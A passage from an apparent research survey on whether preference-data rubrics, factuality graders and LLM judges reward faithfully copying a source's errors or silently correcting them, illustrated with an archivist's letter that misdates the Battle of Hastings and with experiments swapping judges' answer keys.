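| Truthfulness | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.25 |

A judge who checks against history rates the faithful copy higher for following the instruction but gives it a lower mean score. Tulu 3 labels the output with the highest mean as chosen and a random output from those with lower means as rejected. These labels don't record the half-point difference between the means. The faithful copy could therefore enter training as an example of what to avoid, despite its full marks for instruction-following.

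To explain why the FaithGap grew most under DPO, Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as rejected because the criterion is to be "harmless and helpful". They saw the gap widen in Tulu 3, among other families, but harmlessness isn't one of Tulu 3's four rubrics. For sources with plain errors, their explanation is more plausible if the penalty comes from the truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness scores. To penalize faithful summaries of racist or dangerous claims, GPT-4o would have had to treat the claims as false or unhelpful, or apply a standard of harm that the rubrics don't contain.

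Some of Tulu 3's preference data doesn't depend on these scores. Of the 271,409 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter model, 19,890 came from a different method. The developers took a prompt with several checkable constraints, such as required keywords, and removed one constraint. They used a response to the original prompt as the chosen output and a response to the loosened version as the rejected one, so the request alone determines the label. The same method could produce pairs about exact copying, but these pairs concern other kinds of constraint.

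The rubrics have spread beyond the two projects. Argilla's *ultrafeedback* documentation, for a software tool that generates preference data, has the same three categories of hallucination. It also has a single overall score, which reserves 5 for outputs that are "Accurate, confident, aligned with instructions, and free of hallucinations". A judge who takes "accurate" to mean true can't give a 5 to a faithful copy of a letter that contains false claims.

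### HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia returned to human labellers for *HelpSteer2*. About 1,000 people in the United States, hired through a contractor, scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. One of the five scores they gave each response was for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The guidelines first define a correct response as one that is "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" and covers everything the instruction requires. This definition favours 1066. The detailed scale partly favours the other date, since it gives full marks to a response that is "completely correct and accurate to what is requested by the prompt". The same sentence also rules out false information, so a labeller could use it to defend either date.

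Labellers should tick one more specific box if the response "Fails to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt". The archivist's letter is part of the prompt and contains a mistake, so on a literal reading they should tick the box for a copy without a note but not for a copy with one. Of these rules, this one comes closest to asking for disclosed disagreement. However, a silent correction might also avoid the tick, because it deals with the mistake, though without telling the reader.

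Later in the guidelines, the same box is labelled "Instruction is based on a false premise", which describes the prompt, not a fault in the response. That label wouldn't apply to the letter, since someone can ask for a transcription without assuming that the letter is true. The guidelines don't specify how ticking the box should affect the score.

Losing marks for correctness probably matters a good deal. Across the dataset, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that factuality matters more to labellers now that nearly all responses are coherent. The definition of correctness also includes completeness, which would raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to facts. To combine the five scores into one for a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the researchers searched for the weights that worked best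 on a benchmark. Correctness received the largest weight, 0.8, compared with 0.65 for helpfulness.

### Instructions that settle the conflict

Some researchers who measure hallucination do specify a standard in their written instructions, but their standards differ. A prompt for judging summaries in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) defines a hallucination as anything that is absent from the article or depends on outside knowledge. *SECA* (2025) counts a response as free of hallucination only if it is both factually correct and faithful to its input. A prompt in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the judge to assess only whether a response follows the instruction, and specifies that a factual error "does not by itself count".

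*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) has a less clear rule, under which an answer should contain "only verifiable facts directly supported by the input context". The judge checks each claim against the context, which suggests fidelity, but a wrong date in the context, such as 1067, isn't a fact, so the rule could also require correctness.

Applied literally to a request for an exact transcription, the four prompts give these results:

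| Judge prompt | 1067, copied | 1066, silently corrected | 1067, with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Single Direction of Truth* | passes | fails | fails, because the note uses outside knowledge |
| *SECA* | fails | fails | probably fails |
| *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* | passes | fails | passes unless the user forbade additions |
| *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* | unclear | fails | unclear |

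None of these prompts produced the preference datasets described above, and their designers didn't write them for transcribing letters that contain false statements. But they show how little text is needed, since one sentence about factual errors in the instruction-following prompt is enough to keep a grader from marking down the faithful copy. A silent correction fails under all four prompts, which makes the labelling rules for preference data look unusually permissive of silent corrections.

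### Published rules for how models should behave

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company called its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

The February 2025 version included the rules "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content" and "Do not lie", both listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The first supports reproducing text that a model might otherwise refuse to handle. It is more relevant to the harmful claims in FaithConflict than to the archivist's letter, which has a wrong date but isn't sensitive.

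OpenAI's 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies, among other changes, how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). How this affects fidelity depends largely on what counts as a premise. If a user asks how old Harold was when his father Edward the Confessor died, a good answer corrects the mistake about his father. If an archivist's letter calls Harold Edward's son and the user wants a transcription, the same mistake is part of the material. A grader who applied a rule about correcting false premises to both cases would mark down the faithful transcription.

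Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Its ideas about honesty include "performative assertions", Anthropic's term for statements such as those a speaker makes when playing devil's advocate or a character (Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

Transcription is similar in that a model that copies 1067 is implicitly claiming that the letter gives that date, which is true, not that the battle took place then. A model that writes 1066 makes a false claim about the letter. So if graders apply a rule against lying to what a transcription asserts, the rule counts against silently correcting the source.

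### How often labellers see an erroneous source

A rule about erroneous sources has little effect if labellers rarely see such sources. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors sort the customer prompts used for the reward model by type. Summarisation made up 4.2%, questions about a supplied text 2.6% and extraction 1.9%, or 8.7% in total. Rewriting, which sometimes calls for fidelity, made up another 6.6%. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up well over half. Translation and transcription had no categories of their own.

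The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. If the same shares held throughout, about 2,900 would have involved summarising a text, extracting information from it or answering questions about it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 50 of those texts contained an error that a labeller would notice. Fewer than 60 prompts would then contain such an error, and the reward model could learn something about fidelity from them only if some outputs kept the error and others changed it.

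HelpSteer2 probably has few such cases too. More than 95% of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues added a small number of prompts for summarisation, extraction and questions about a text, because they thought ShareGPT would underrepresent these. The average prompt was 712 characters long, compared with 2,491 in the original HelpSteer, which consisted entirely of business tasks with documents attached. They also filtered out non-English prompts and told labellers to skip any task that required fluency in another language, which excludes nearly all translation.

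UltraFeedback contains many more kinds of task, because Cui and colleagues drew part of it from FLAN, a large collection of public language tasks, though they left out very long prompts. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, and the training set of FalseQA, whose questions have false premises. In both, a good answer often contradicts something the question states or suggests. They didn't add a matching set of prompts in which a good answer preserves something false.

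None of these papers reports how many of its prompts ask for a faithful version of a text that contains an error. The tick-box in HelpSteer2 could have given a rough count of prompts that contain mistakes, but the dataset's published statistics cover only the five scores and the lengths of prompts and responses.

If such prompts are as rare as these figures suggest, the ambiguous rules can't have done much harm directly. If a model learned to correct sources, the habit would have to carry over from ordinary questions, where labellers often and rightly reward correcting a false premise. Rewriting the instructions would then change little unless developers also added prompts with erroneous sources for labellers to apply the new rule to.

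### From the written rule to the label

The wording of a rule shows which answer it favours, but labellers may apply it loosely or not at all. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so even with shared instructions, judgments depended a good deal on the individual labeller. The labellers also had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and someone who doesn't realise that a transcription should preserve the source's errors will apply the wrong part of the definition of "truthful" in good faith.

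Quality control can remove the hardest cases. Wang and colleagues discarded prompts when labellers' helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. If two labellers gave the faithful copy of the letter a 4 and a third gave it a 1 for the wrong date, the pair might well be discarded. The filter makes the data more consistent, but it also removes examples that could have helped a reward model distinguish fidelity from correctness.

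For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues required GPT-4 to write a short rationale for every score it gave. A researcher could find the summaries and translations in the dataset whose source contains an error, then use the rationales to count how often GPT-4 took marks off because the output had kept the error.

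## How factuality graders score a faithful report of a false source

Labellers with a vague rubric may or may not check the archivist's letter against history. A factuality grader follows a fixed procedure, so we can work out in advance how it should score a faithful summary of that letter. In the common designs, the summary loses marks for every error it repeats from the letter, unless the procedure tracks who makes each claim.

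### Splitting, searching and scoring

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", which are short sentences containing one piece of information. People then checked every fact against Wikipedia. The automated version uses one model to split the text, retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and asks another model whether each fact is true given those passages. The score of an answer y is

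f(y) = (facts in y that C supports) / (all facts in y),

where C is the knowledge source. ChatGPT's average was 58.3%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could cover other subjects. It also added two steps, which Song, Kim and Iyyer describe in *VERISCORE* (2024). After the text is split into claims, a model rewrites each claim to resolve vague references such as "he", and a relevance check then decides whether the claim is worth verifying. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this work.

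SAFE also changed how verdicts are combined into a score, because a model can get a high share of supported claims by writing very little. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims needed for full coverage. Precision is P = S/n, coverage is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Song and colleagues use the same formula in VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims.

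Suppose a model summarises the archivist's letter in five plain sentences, one for each claim. The rewriting step might change "the battle" to "the Battle of Hastings", but little else. A search supports three claims and contradicts the other two, that Harold was Edward's son and that the battle took place in 1067. The FActScore formula gives 3/5. If K is 5, precision and coverage are both 0.6, so the second formula also gives 0.6. A summary that silently corrects both errors gets 1 from either formula.

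The exact fraction depends on how the grader splits the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so a true sentence can count several times. But the corrected summary always scores higher, because it contains no false claims however the grader splits it.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, train a model with a stricter score as the reward. They collect up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. When the model in training writes an answer, the grader picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages and gives them to a verifier, Qwen3-32B, along with the prompt and the whole answer, which is not split into claims. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 otherwise.

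The table shows both kinds of score for four summaries of the letter, judged first against history and then against the letter. These are the scores a grader would give if it followed its rules literally and treated every sentence as a claim about the world. The summary with notes contains seven claims, the letter's five plus two corrections.

| Summary | Share of claims, history | All-or-nothing, history | Share of claims, letter | All-or-nothing, letter |
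|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3/5 | 0 | 5/5 | 1 |
| Silently corrected | 5/5 | 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| False claims left out | 3/3 | 1 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Faithful, with corrections in notes | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 |

Changing the standard reverses the order of the first two summaries. The summary with notes never gets full marks. The summary that leaves out the false claims gets full marks everywhere in the table, because none of these scores measures coverage. With K at 5, SAFE's formula would lower its score against history to 0.75, still higher than the faithful summary's 0.6.

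The two kinds of score also reward different ways of cheating. Adding five true sentences about the Norman Conquest would raise the faithful summary's share of correct claims from 3/5 to 8/10. Correcting the date but leaving Harold as Edward's son would raise it from 3/5 to 4/5. The all-or-nothing reward would stay at 0 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt and measure how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If six summaries keep both errors and two correct them, the corrected summaries score about +1.7 and the faithful ones about −0.6, so training favours the corrections.

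All this follows from the published rules, but Chen and colleagues didn't test summaries of false documents, and the verifier might judge better than its instructions require. They measured factuality in ordinary answers. For Qwen3-8B, the average share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions, where the model could say it didn't know, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Its average score on ten benchmarks of general ability hardly changed, from 61.6 to 62.2.

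Those benchmarks cover instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. None is designed to test whether a model preserves errors in a source, so the near-constant average doesn't show whether the training reduced fidelity. The researchers also say they are targeting "extrinsic" hallucination, meaning false content that comes from the model itself, rather than output that conflicts with material in the prompt.

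Their results do suggest that a model might respond to a false letter by leaving out the error. In biographies, the trained model made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). It had learned mainly to leave out doubtful claims. If it did the same with documents, it might omit 1067 without writing 1066. That would often be acceptable in a summary, but it would leave a gap in a transcription.

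It is unclear how often the training included such documents. Chen and colleagues took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and filtered them for answers with checkable facts. The prompt they print for this filter is identical to the one for verifying claims, so it doesn't show how the filter treated requests to summarise or translate a text.

### Losing and keeping "the letter says"

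The calculation changes if the summary reads "The letter says the battle took place in 1067." That sentence is true, but the grader's verdict depends first on whether the splitting and rewriting steps keep the words "the letter says."

The splitting prompt in *FActScore* gives eight worked examples, all from biographies and none with reported speech. One example drops a qualifying phrase. The original sentence says the astronaut Michael Collins was the "back-up Command Module Pilot" for Gemini 7, but the list of facts includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission." A model that followed this example could turn the sentence about the letter into "The battle took place in 1067" and then mark that claim false. SAFE uses the same splitting prompt with a short description of the task added.

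Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how often adding missing context changes a claim's verdict. They took claims extracted from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, produced a second version of each with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 12.5% of the claims extracted by SAFE and 11.5% of those extracted by their own method, Claimify. These figures cover every kind of missing context, including times and places, and some of the changes probably came from searching twice. They show that the wording of an extracted claim can decide its verdict, but not how often a missing "the letter says" is responsible.

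More recent prompts generally preserve attribution. Claimify's prompt tells the model that when a sentence reports what someone said, "it is critical that you retain this context". The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats "X says Y" as a checkable fact about X's statement, even if Y is speculation. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) requires every extracted claim to be true if the original text is true. This rules out dropping the attribution, because it can be true that the letter gives 1067 but false that the battle took place then.

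The prompt that Metropolitansky and Larson use to test extracted claims includes an exception for phrases such as "According to [citation]", which the grader ignores when the source is undefined. A summary that begins "According to the document" could fall under this exception if the grader doesn't know which document that is.

Even if the attribution survives, the grader still needs to see the letter. A web search won't find a private letter in an archive, so it can neither support nor contradict a claim about what the letter says. Graders deal with missing evidence differently. VeriScore puts inconclusive claims in the same category as contradicted ones, whereas the all-or-nothing reward penalises only contradictions. The rules give these results if the graders have web evidence alone:

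| Claim to check | VeriScore | All-or-nothing reward | Check against the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battle took place in 1067 | fails | fails | passes |
| The battle took place in 1066 | passes | passes | fails |
| The letter says it took place in 1067 | fails | passes | passes |
| The letter says it took place in 1066 | fails | passes | fails |

Neither of the graders that use web evidence can distinguish the true report of the letter from the false one. In the verification prompt for their version of VeriScore, for example, Chen and colleagues tell the verifier to mark a claim inconclusive if it refers to something unidentified, such as "a book", and "the letter" would be just as vague to a verifier that sees one claim at a time. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding "the letter says" protects a faithful summary, but it protects a summary that misquotes the letter just as much.

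Fidelity is easier to check when the source is published. The fact-checking agent in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) has separate instructions for quotations, which direct it to look for the original transcript and check whether someone invented the quotation, cut it short or spliced it together. This amounts to a fidelity check, and it works when the agent can find the original.

### When the attribution is in the request

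A transcription normally doesn't include phrases like "the letter says". The archivist's request is what attributes the whole output to the letter, so a grader given the lines without the request treats them as plain statements about history.

In one error that Min and colleagues examined, PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, wrote that Chadwick Boseman's achievements "will surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. The words came almost exactly from the Wikipedia article, where they were part of a quotation from a journalist at *The Guardian*. The annotators were right to mark the claim as not supported, because PerplexityAI had presented one writer's opinion as fact in a biography. If someone had asked for an exact copy of the journalist's sentence, the same words would have been correct.

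FActScore uses the request mainly to decide whether a fact is relevant. Its human annotators saw the request but were instructed to "make each text factually correct based on Wikipedia", and they edited the text as well as labelling it. An annotator following those instructions would change 1067 to 1066 in a transcription of the letter. The annotators also had to judge each fact in the context of its original sentence. The automated version removes even this protection, because the verifier receives only the fact and the retrieved passages.

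In the all-or-nothing reward, the verifier receives the full prompt, including any letter pasted into it. Its instructions call for a low score for "anything that contradicts the world knowledge shown in the search results", and they contain no rule for requests to copy or summarise a supplied text. But they also list wrong attribution as an error, so the verifier could score 1067 as what the archivist asked for and 1066 as a misreport of the letter. Under these instructions the correction would probably score higher, but this could be tested by running the verifier on pairs of faithful and corrected transcriptions.

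### Using the source as the standard

The simplest fix for a fidelity task is to check the output against the letter instead of Wikipedia. The FActScore formula allows this, because C can be any knowledge source. Min and colleagues argue that factual precision should be measured against a source that users trust, and suggest news articles for recent events and scientific papers for research findings. The archivist doesn't trust the letter's history, but a report of what the letter says can only be checked against the letter.

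*SEVA* (2026) presents a grader built for this kind of check. Its prompt contains a claim, a source and the question "Is this claim attributable to the source?" In one example, the claim says that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source says 500 volunteers from 8 countries. The grader rejects the claim and recommends changing 12 to 8. Given the letter and a summary that puts the date at 1066, it should likewise reject the date and recommend 1067.

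In that example, the grader accepts "500 participants" as a match for "500 volunteers", which is reasonable for a summary. In a transcription, the change would be a copying error, and a grader that compares meanings would miss it. Grading a transcription requires comparing the actual words, for example with the word error rate used in FaithC4.

Checking each claim against the source also misses omissions, as the score for the summary without the false claims shows. For a question such as "When was the battle?", this check would reward the wrong answer if the source had the date wrong.

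A grader with the right source may still rely on its prior knowledge. One claim that Min and colleagues used to test automated verifiers was that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The passage described him as Canadian, but several verifiers marked the claim as supported, apparently because his name suggested that he was Nigerian. Such a verifier might also ignore a letter about Hastings. The next experiments test this problem directly by giving LLM judges an answer key that contradicts their prior knowledge.

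Developers can also use source-based grading in training. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) train models that search for information over several steps, and reward them partly for reasoning that makes proper use of what they retrieve. Their model scored around 14% higher on using the retrieved text than a similar model trained only on its final answers, and it also answered more questions correctly. This is encouraging for ordinary question answering, where better use of good evidence should improve both. The result doesn't show how the reward would work with a false document, since a model could score well on fidelity by reasoning carefully from the document to a wrong answer.

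### Labelling fidelity and correctness separately

Ma and colleagues built a grader, the Thinking-supervised Reward Model, that judges both faithfulness and correctness. They started with 2,133 queries from a Tencent search engine and 8,648 answers, which they divided into 93,322 sentences. One annotator labelled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the retrieved documents. A different annotator then saw that label, checked the sentence against the web and other references, decided whether it was correct, and wrote a short reason. About 87% of the sentences were correct.

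The grader learns to work in the same order, giving a verdict on faithfulness, then a reason, then a verdict on correctness. After training it on the annotators' examples, Ma and colleagues improved it by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = c + 0.5f,

where c is the score for its judgement of correctness and f the score for its judgement of faithfulness. They added a further bonus for spotting incorrect sentences, which are much rarer than correct ones.

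This formula scores the grader's verdicts, not the answers, so a faithful but false sentence does not earn half a point. For a sentence that repeats the letter's 1067, the grader scores highest by reporting that it is faithful and incorrect.

The answering model gets a different reward, which combines the grader's verdict on correctness with a separate score for which answer is more useful, but leaves out the verdict on faithfulness. If someone used this reward for a summary of the letter, the sentence with 1067 would get 0 for correctness and the one with 1066 would get 1, even though the grader had correctly identified which was faithful.

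Separate labels helped the grader find mistakes, though not by much. The table gives its F1 score on incorrect sentences and how often it identified the worst of several answers to the same query:

| Grader | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores for whole answers | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Trained on correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness labels added | 0.324 | 34.8% |
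| Written reasons added | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The faithfulness labels alone made almost no difference, and the written reasons helped more. Even the best version failed to identify the worst answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

The effect on the answering model was larger. On 94 difficult queries, the number of answers with no incorrect sentences rose from 48 to 59 when Ma and colleagues combined the grader with the usefulness score. On 100 queries from a public Chinese dataset, it rose from 66 to 86. With the usefulness score alone, the numbers rose to 53 and 76. GPT-4.1 judged correctness in these tests. The researchers didn't report whether the trained model's answers became more or less faithful to the documents, so the experiment can't show whether it learned to override them.

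### The case for grading correctness

Ma and colleagues have a good reason for leaving faithfulness out of the final reward. Search users want the truth, and the pages a search engine retrieves may be wrong, out of date or in conflict with one another. Rewarding agreement with those pages would make models rely on them even more, including when the models know better. The researchers want models to check a doubtful page against what they already know, as a person would.

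In one of their examples, a user asks how to calculate the penalty when a seller refuses to deliver goods. A retrieved page states that China's E-Commerce Law entitles the buyer to between three and ten times the price. The answer repeats this, saying the law "purportedly" requires it. The annotators marked the sentence as faithful but incorrect, because compensation should depend on the contract or the actual loss. Marking the answer down is right here, because someone who relied on the page could go into a dispute badly mistaken about their rights, and "purportedly" is a weak warning.

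If the user had instead asked for a summary of the page, the figures would belong in it. Whether "purportedly" would also belong depends on the grading scheme. Ma and colleagues' annotators accepted the hedged sentence as faithful, but it would probably fail under Zahraei and colleagues' rules because it weakens the page's claim.

The argument for correctness is also incomplete within question answering, because the reward treats a true sentence the same whether or not the documents support it. In another example, an answer gives the calories in ham sausage without a source, and the annotators accept it as correct. That does no harm if the model presents the figure as general knowledge. But if the answer cites a retrieved page for it, the user is misled about where the correct figure came from. A lawyer or historian who follows the citation will find that the page doesn't contain the claim,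 and a grader that passes the sentence as correct gives no training signal for fixing the citation.

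## Experiments on LLM judges whose own knowledge contradicts the answer key

The most direct evidence on whether LLM judges follow a source that contradicts their own knowledge comes from question answering. Researchers can replace a correct answer key with a false one and check whether the grades change to match.

### Swapping the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built FaithC4, ran this experiment in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three public collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly about people) and SciQ (school science). They took another 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

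The researchers made false keys in two ways. For a random swap, they replaced the correct answer with one of the same type from another question in the same collection, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. One of these keys names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and another gives the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The researchers dropped any plausible answer that one of their judges considered correct.

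GPT-4o then wrote out the true answer and the false answer in full sentences. Each question therefore had two keys and two candidate answers, which gives four pairings:

| | Candidate gives the true answer | Candidate gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key is true | should pass | should fail |
| Key is false | should fail | should pass |

Thirteen judges graded the pairings: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. For either kind of key, a judge's accuracy is

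ACC = ½ × (share of matching answers it passes + share of non-matching answers it fails).

The main measure is the difference between the two accuracies, which Lee and colleagues call the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap:

gap = ACC with true keys − ACC with false keys.

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of zero. A judge that fails every answer scores 50% with either kind of key. A judge that ignores the key and grades for truth scores 0% with false keys, because it fails the answer that matches the key and passes the one that doesn't.

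### GPT-4o on science questions

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 48.7 points, from 98.5% to 49.8%. Given a false key, it correctly failed 85.5% of the true answers but passed only 14.0% of the answers that matched the key, which averages to 49.8%.

Given a true key, it had failed 97.6% of the non-matching answers and passed 96.3% of the matching ones. Its accuracy therefore fell by 12.1 points on non-matching answers and by 82.3 points on matching ones, so nearly seven-eighths of the loss came from rejecting answers that agreed with the key. (The figures for true keys average 97.0%, a little below the 98.5% in the main results. The discrepancy doesn't affect the pattern.)

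GPT-4o failed most of the true answers to these questions. A judge that had replaced the key with its own knowledge would have passed most of them, so GPT-4o's results don't quite support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that judges put their parametric knowledge ahead of the key. GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to match the key and also be true, which is impossible when the key is false. The factual-correctness rule had the same effect on the archivist's letter, where neither 1067 nor 1066 could pass.

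Other judges failed in other ways. The table shows how often seven of them passed each candidate on SciQ when the key was false:

| Judge | Random swap: matches the key | Random swap: true answer | Plausible swap: matches the key | Plausible swap: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% | 97.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 96.0% | 22.3% |
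| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |

With random swaps, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B passed the true answer much more often than the one that matched the key. A model trained with their verdicts as rewards would learn to override the key. With GPT-4o's verdicts, it would learn almost no preference between following the key and overriding it. The smaller reasoning model passed most answers of both kinds, so its main error was accepting true answers that contradicted the key.

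The plausible swaps are closer to the archivist's problem, since 1067 is the kind of mistake a person makes, and the results for them are less alarming than the headline figures. In all four collections, each of the 13 judges passed the answer that matched the false key more often than the true answer. But faithful answers still lost marks because of the error. GPT-4o passed 99.1% of answers that matched the key when the key was true and 60.5% when it was plausibly false.

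Some of the high figures also reflect lenience. Qwen-2.5-72B passed about 31% of the plausible false answers even when given the true key, so its 97.3% doesn't show that it followed the false key closely.

### Why the judges depart from the key

Lee and colleagues ran three tests of whether stored knowledge causes the failures. In the first, they asked each judge the questions, kept those where its answer differed from the original key, and used that answer as the new key. The gap almost vanished on NQ-Open, so swapping the key does not by itself cause the failures.

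This evidence is weaker than it looks. On these questions, the original key contradicted the judge's answer. If any contradiction were enough to cause errors, the judges should have done worse with the original keys than with the new ones, making the gap negative. One likely reason it wasn't negative is that judges have only weak or approximate knowledge on questions they get "wrong". For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original key was "separationism".

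The second test varied how well known the false answer was. For questions about people, the researchers replaced the right person with one of the 50 people in PopQA whose Wikipedia pages were viewed most, or one of the 50 whose pages were viewed least. In one key, Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, and in another, Jeong Ji-u is the father of the politician Ramkarpal Singh. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A model that has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson has more reason to treat that key as wrong.

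The third test grouped the FreshQA questions by how quickly the answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. Models see a stable fact repeated in the same form throughout their training data, so they probably learn it more firmly.

The second and third tests support the explanation better than the first, although both are correlational. They also suggest that a fidelity grader would be least reliable on famous facts that never change. For example, a judge is more likely to reject a faithfully copied wrong date if it is for the Battle of Hastings than if it is for a parish boundary dispute. Errors about famous facts are the easiest for a human reader to catch, which limits the harm somewhat.

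### Instructions to follow the key

The judges used the grading template for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The template mostly defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the answer key, which it calls the "gold target". But it accepts hedged answers only if they contain "no incorrect information or contradictions", and it names the grades "correct" and "incorrect". A judge could reasonably take this wording to mean that a false answer should fail even when it matches the key.

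Lee and colleagues therefore tried clearer prompts with GPT-4o. One, called Direct, warns that the key may differ from the judge's knowledge and tells the judge to rely only on the key. Another gives worked examples with swapped keys, such as grading Joyce John II as the correct answer to who was the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. A third asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and a fourth takes a majority vote over several such attempts. The table shows the gap in percentage points:

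| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The Direct prompt kept the ambiguous wording but explicitly overruled it, and a gap of 34.1 points remained on SciQ, so unclear instructions can explain only part of the problem. They do matter, though, since GPT-4o's gap on the same questions was 74.3 points with an older grading template from another research group.

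Asking for reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps in all four collections but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. Since accuracy with true keys can't exceed 100%, a 66.2-point gap means that accuracy with false keys was at most 33.8%. A judge that failed every answer would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must have moved closer to grading for truth alone, passing at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the key, up from 14.5%.

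The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge used outside knowledge in its written reasoning. On the Mowgli question, it wrote that the key was incorrect, that the candidate had repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate's answer wrong. These cases explain how the extra errors arose, but they don't show the overall effect of reasoning, because the researchers selected only verdicts it had made worse. On PopQA, reasoning reduced the gap even for random swaps.

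Valjakka and colleagues compared a prompt asking judges whether the key supported an answer with one asking whether the answer was factually correct. The keys were true but short, and the answers sometimes added true details. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the correctness prompt brought the verdicts closer to those of people grading for correctness. So the wording of the prompt does affect the verdicts when the key is true. The size of the effect varied among judges, and the results for the two frontier judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed that it didn't depend on capability alone.

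*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges that classify requests as safe or unsafe. When a prompt redefined what counted as unsafe, the judges mostly kept to the standard they had learned in training. They responded more to new facts. Explaining the unfamiliar terms in 194 requests that contained slang or events from after July 2024 raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help with a second set of requests in four other languages, probably because the judges' stored knowledge already covered most of the terms. Judges with little stored knowledge of fast-changing facts also relied more on the prompt. But safety is a special case because developers train models heavily on a particular boundary between safe and unsafe.

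### Whether more capable judges do better

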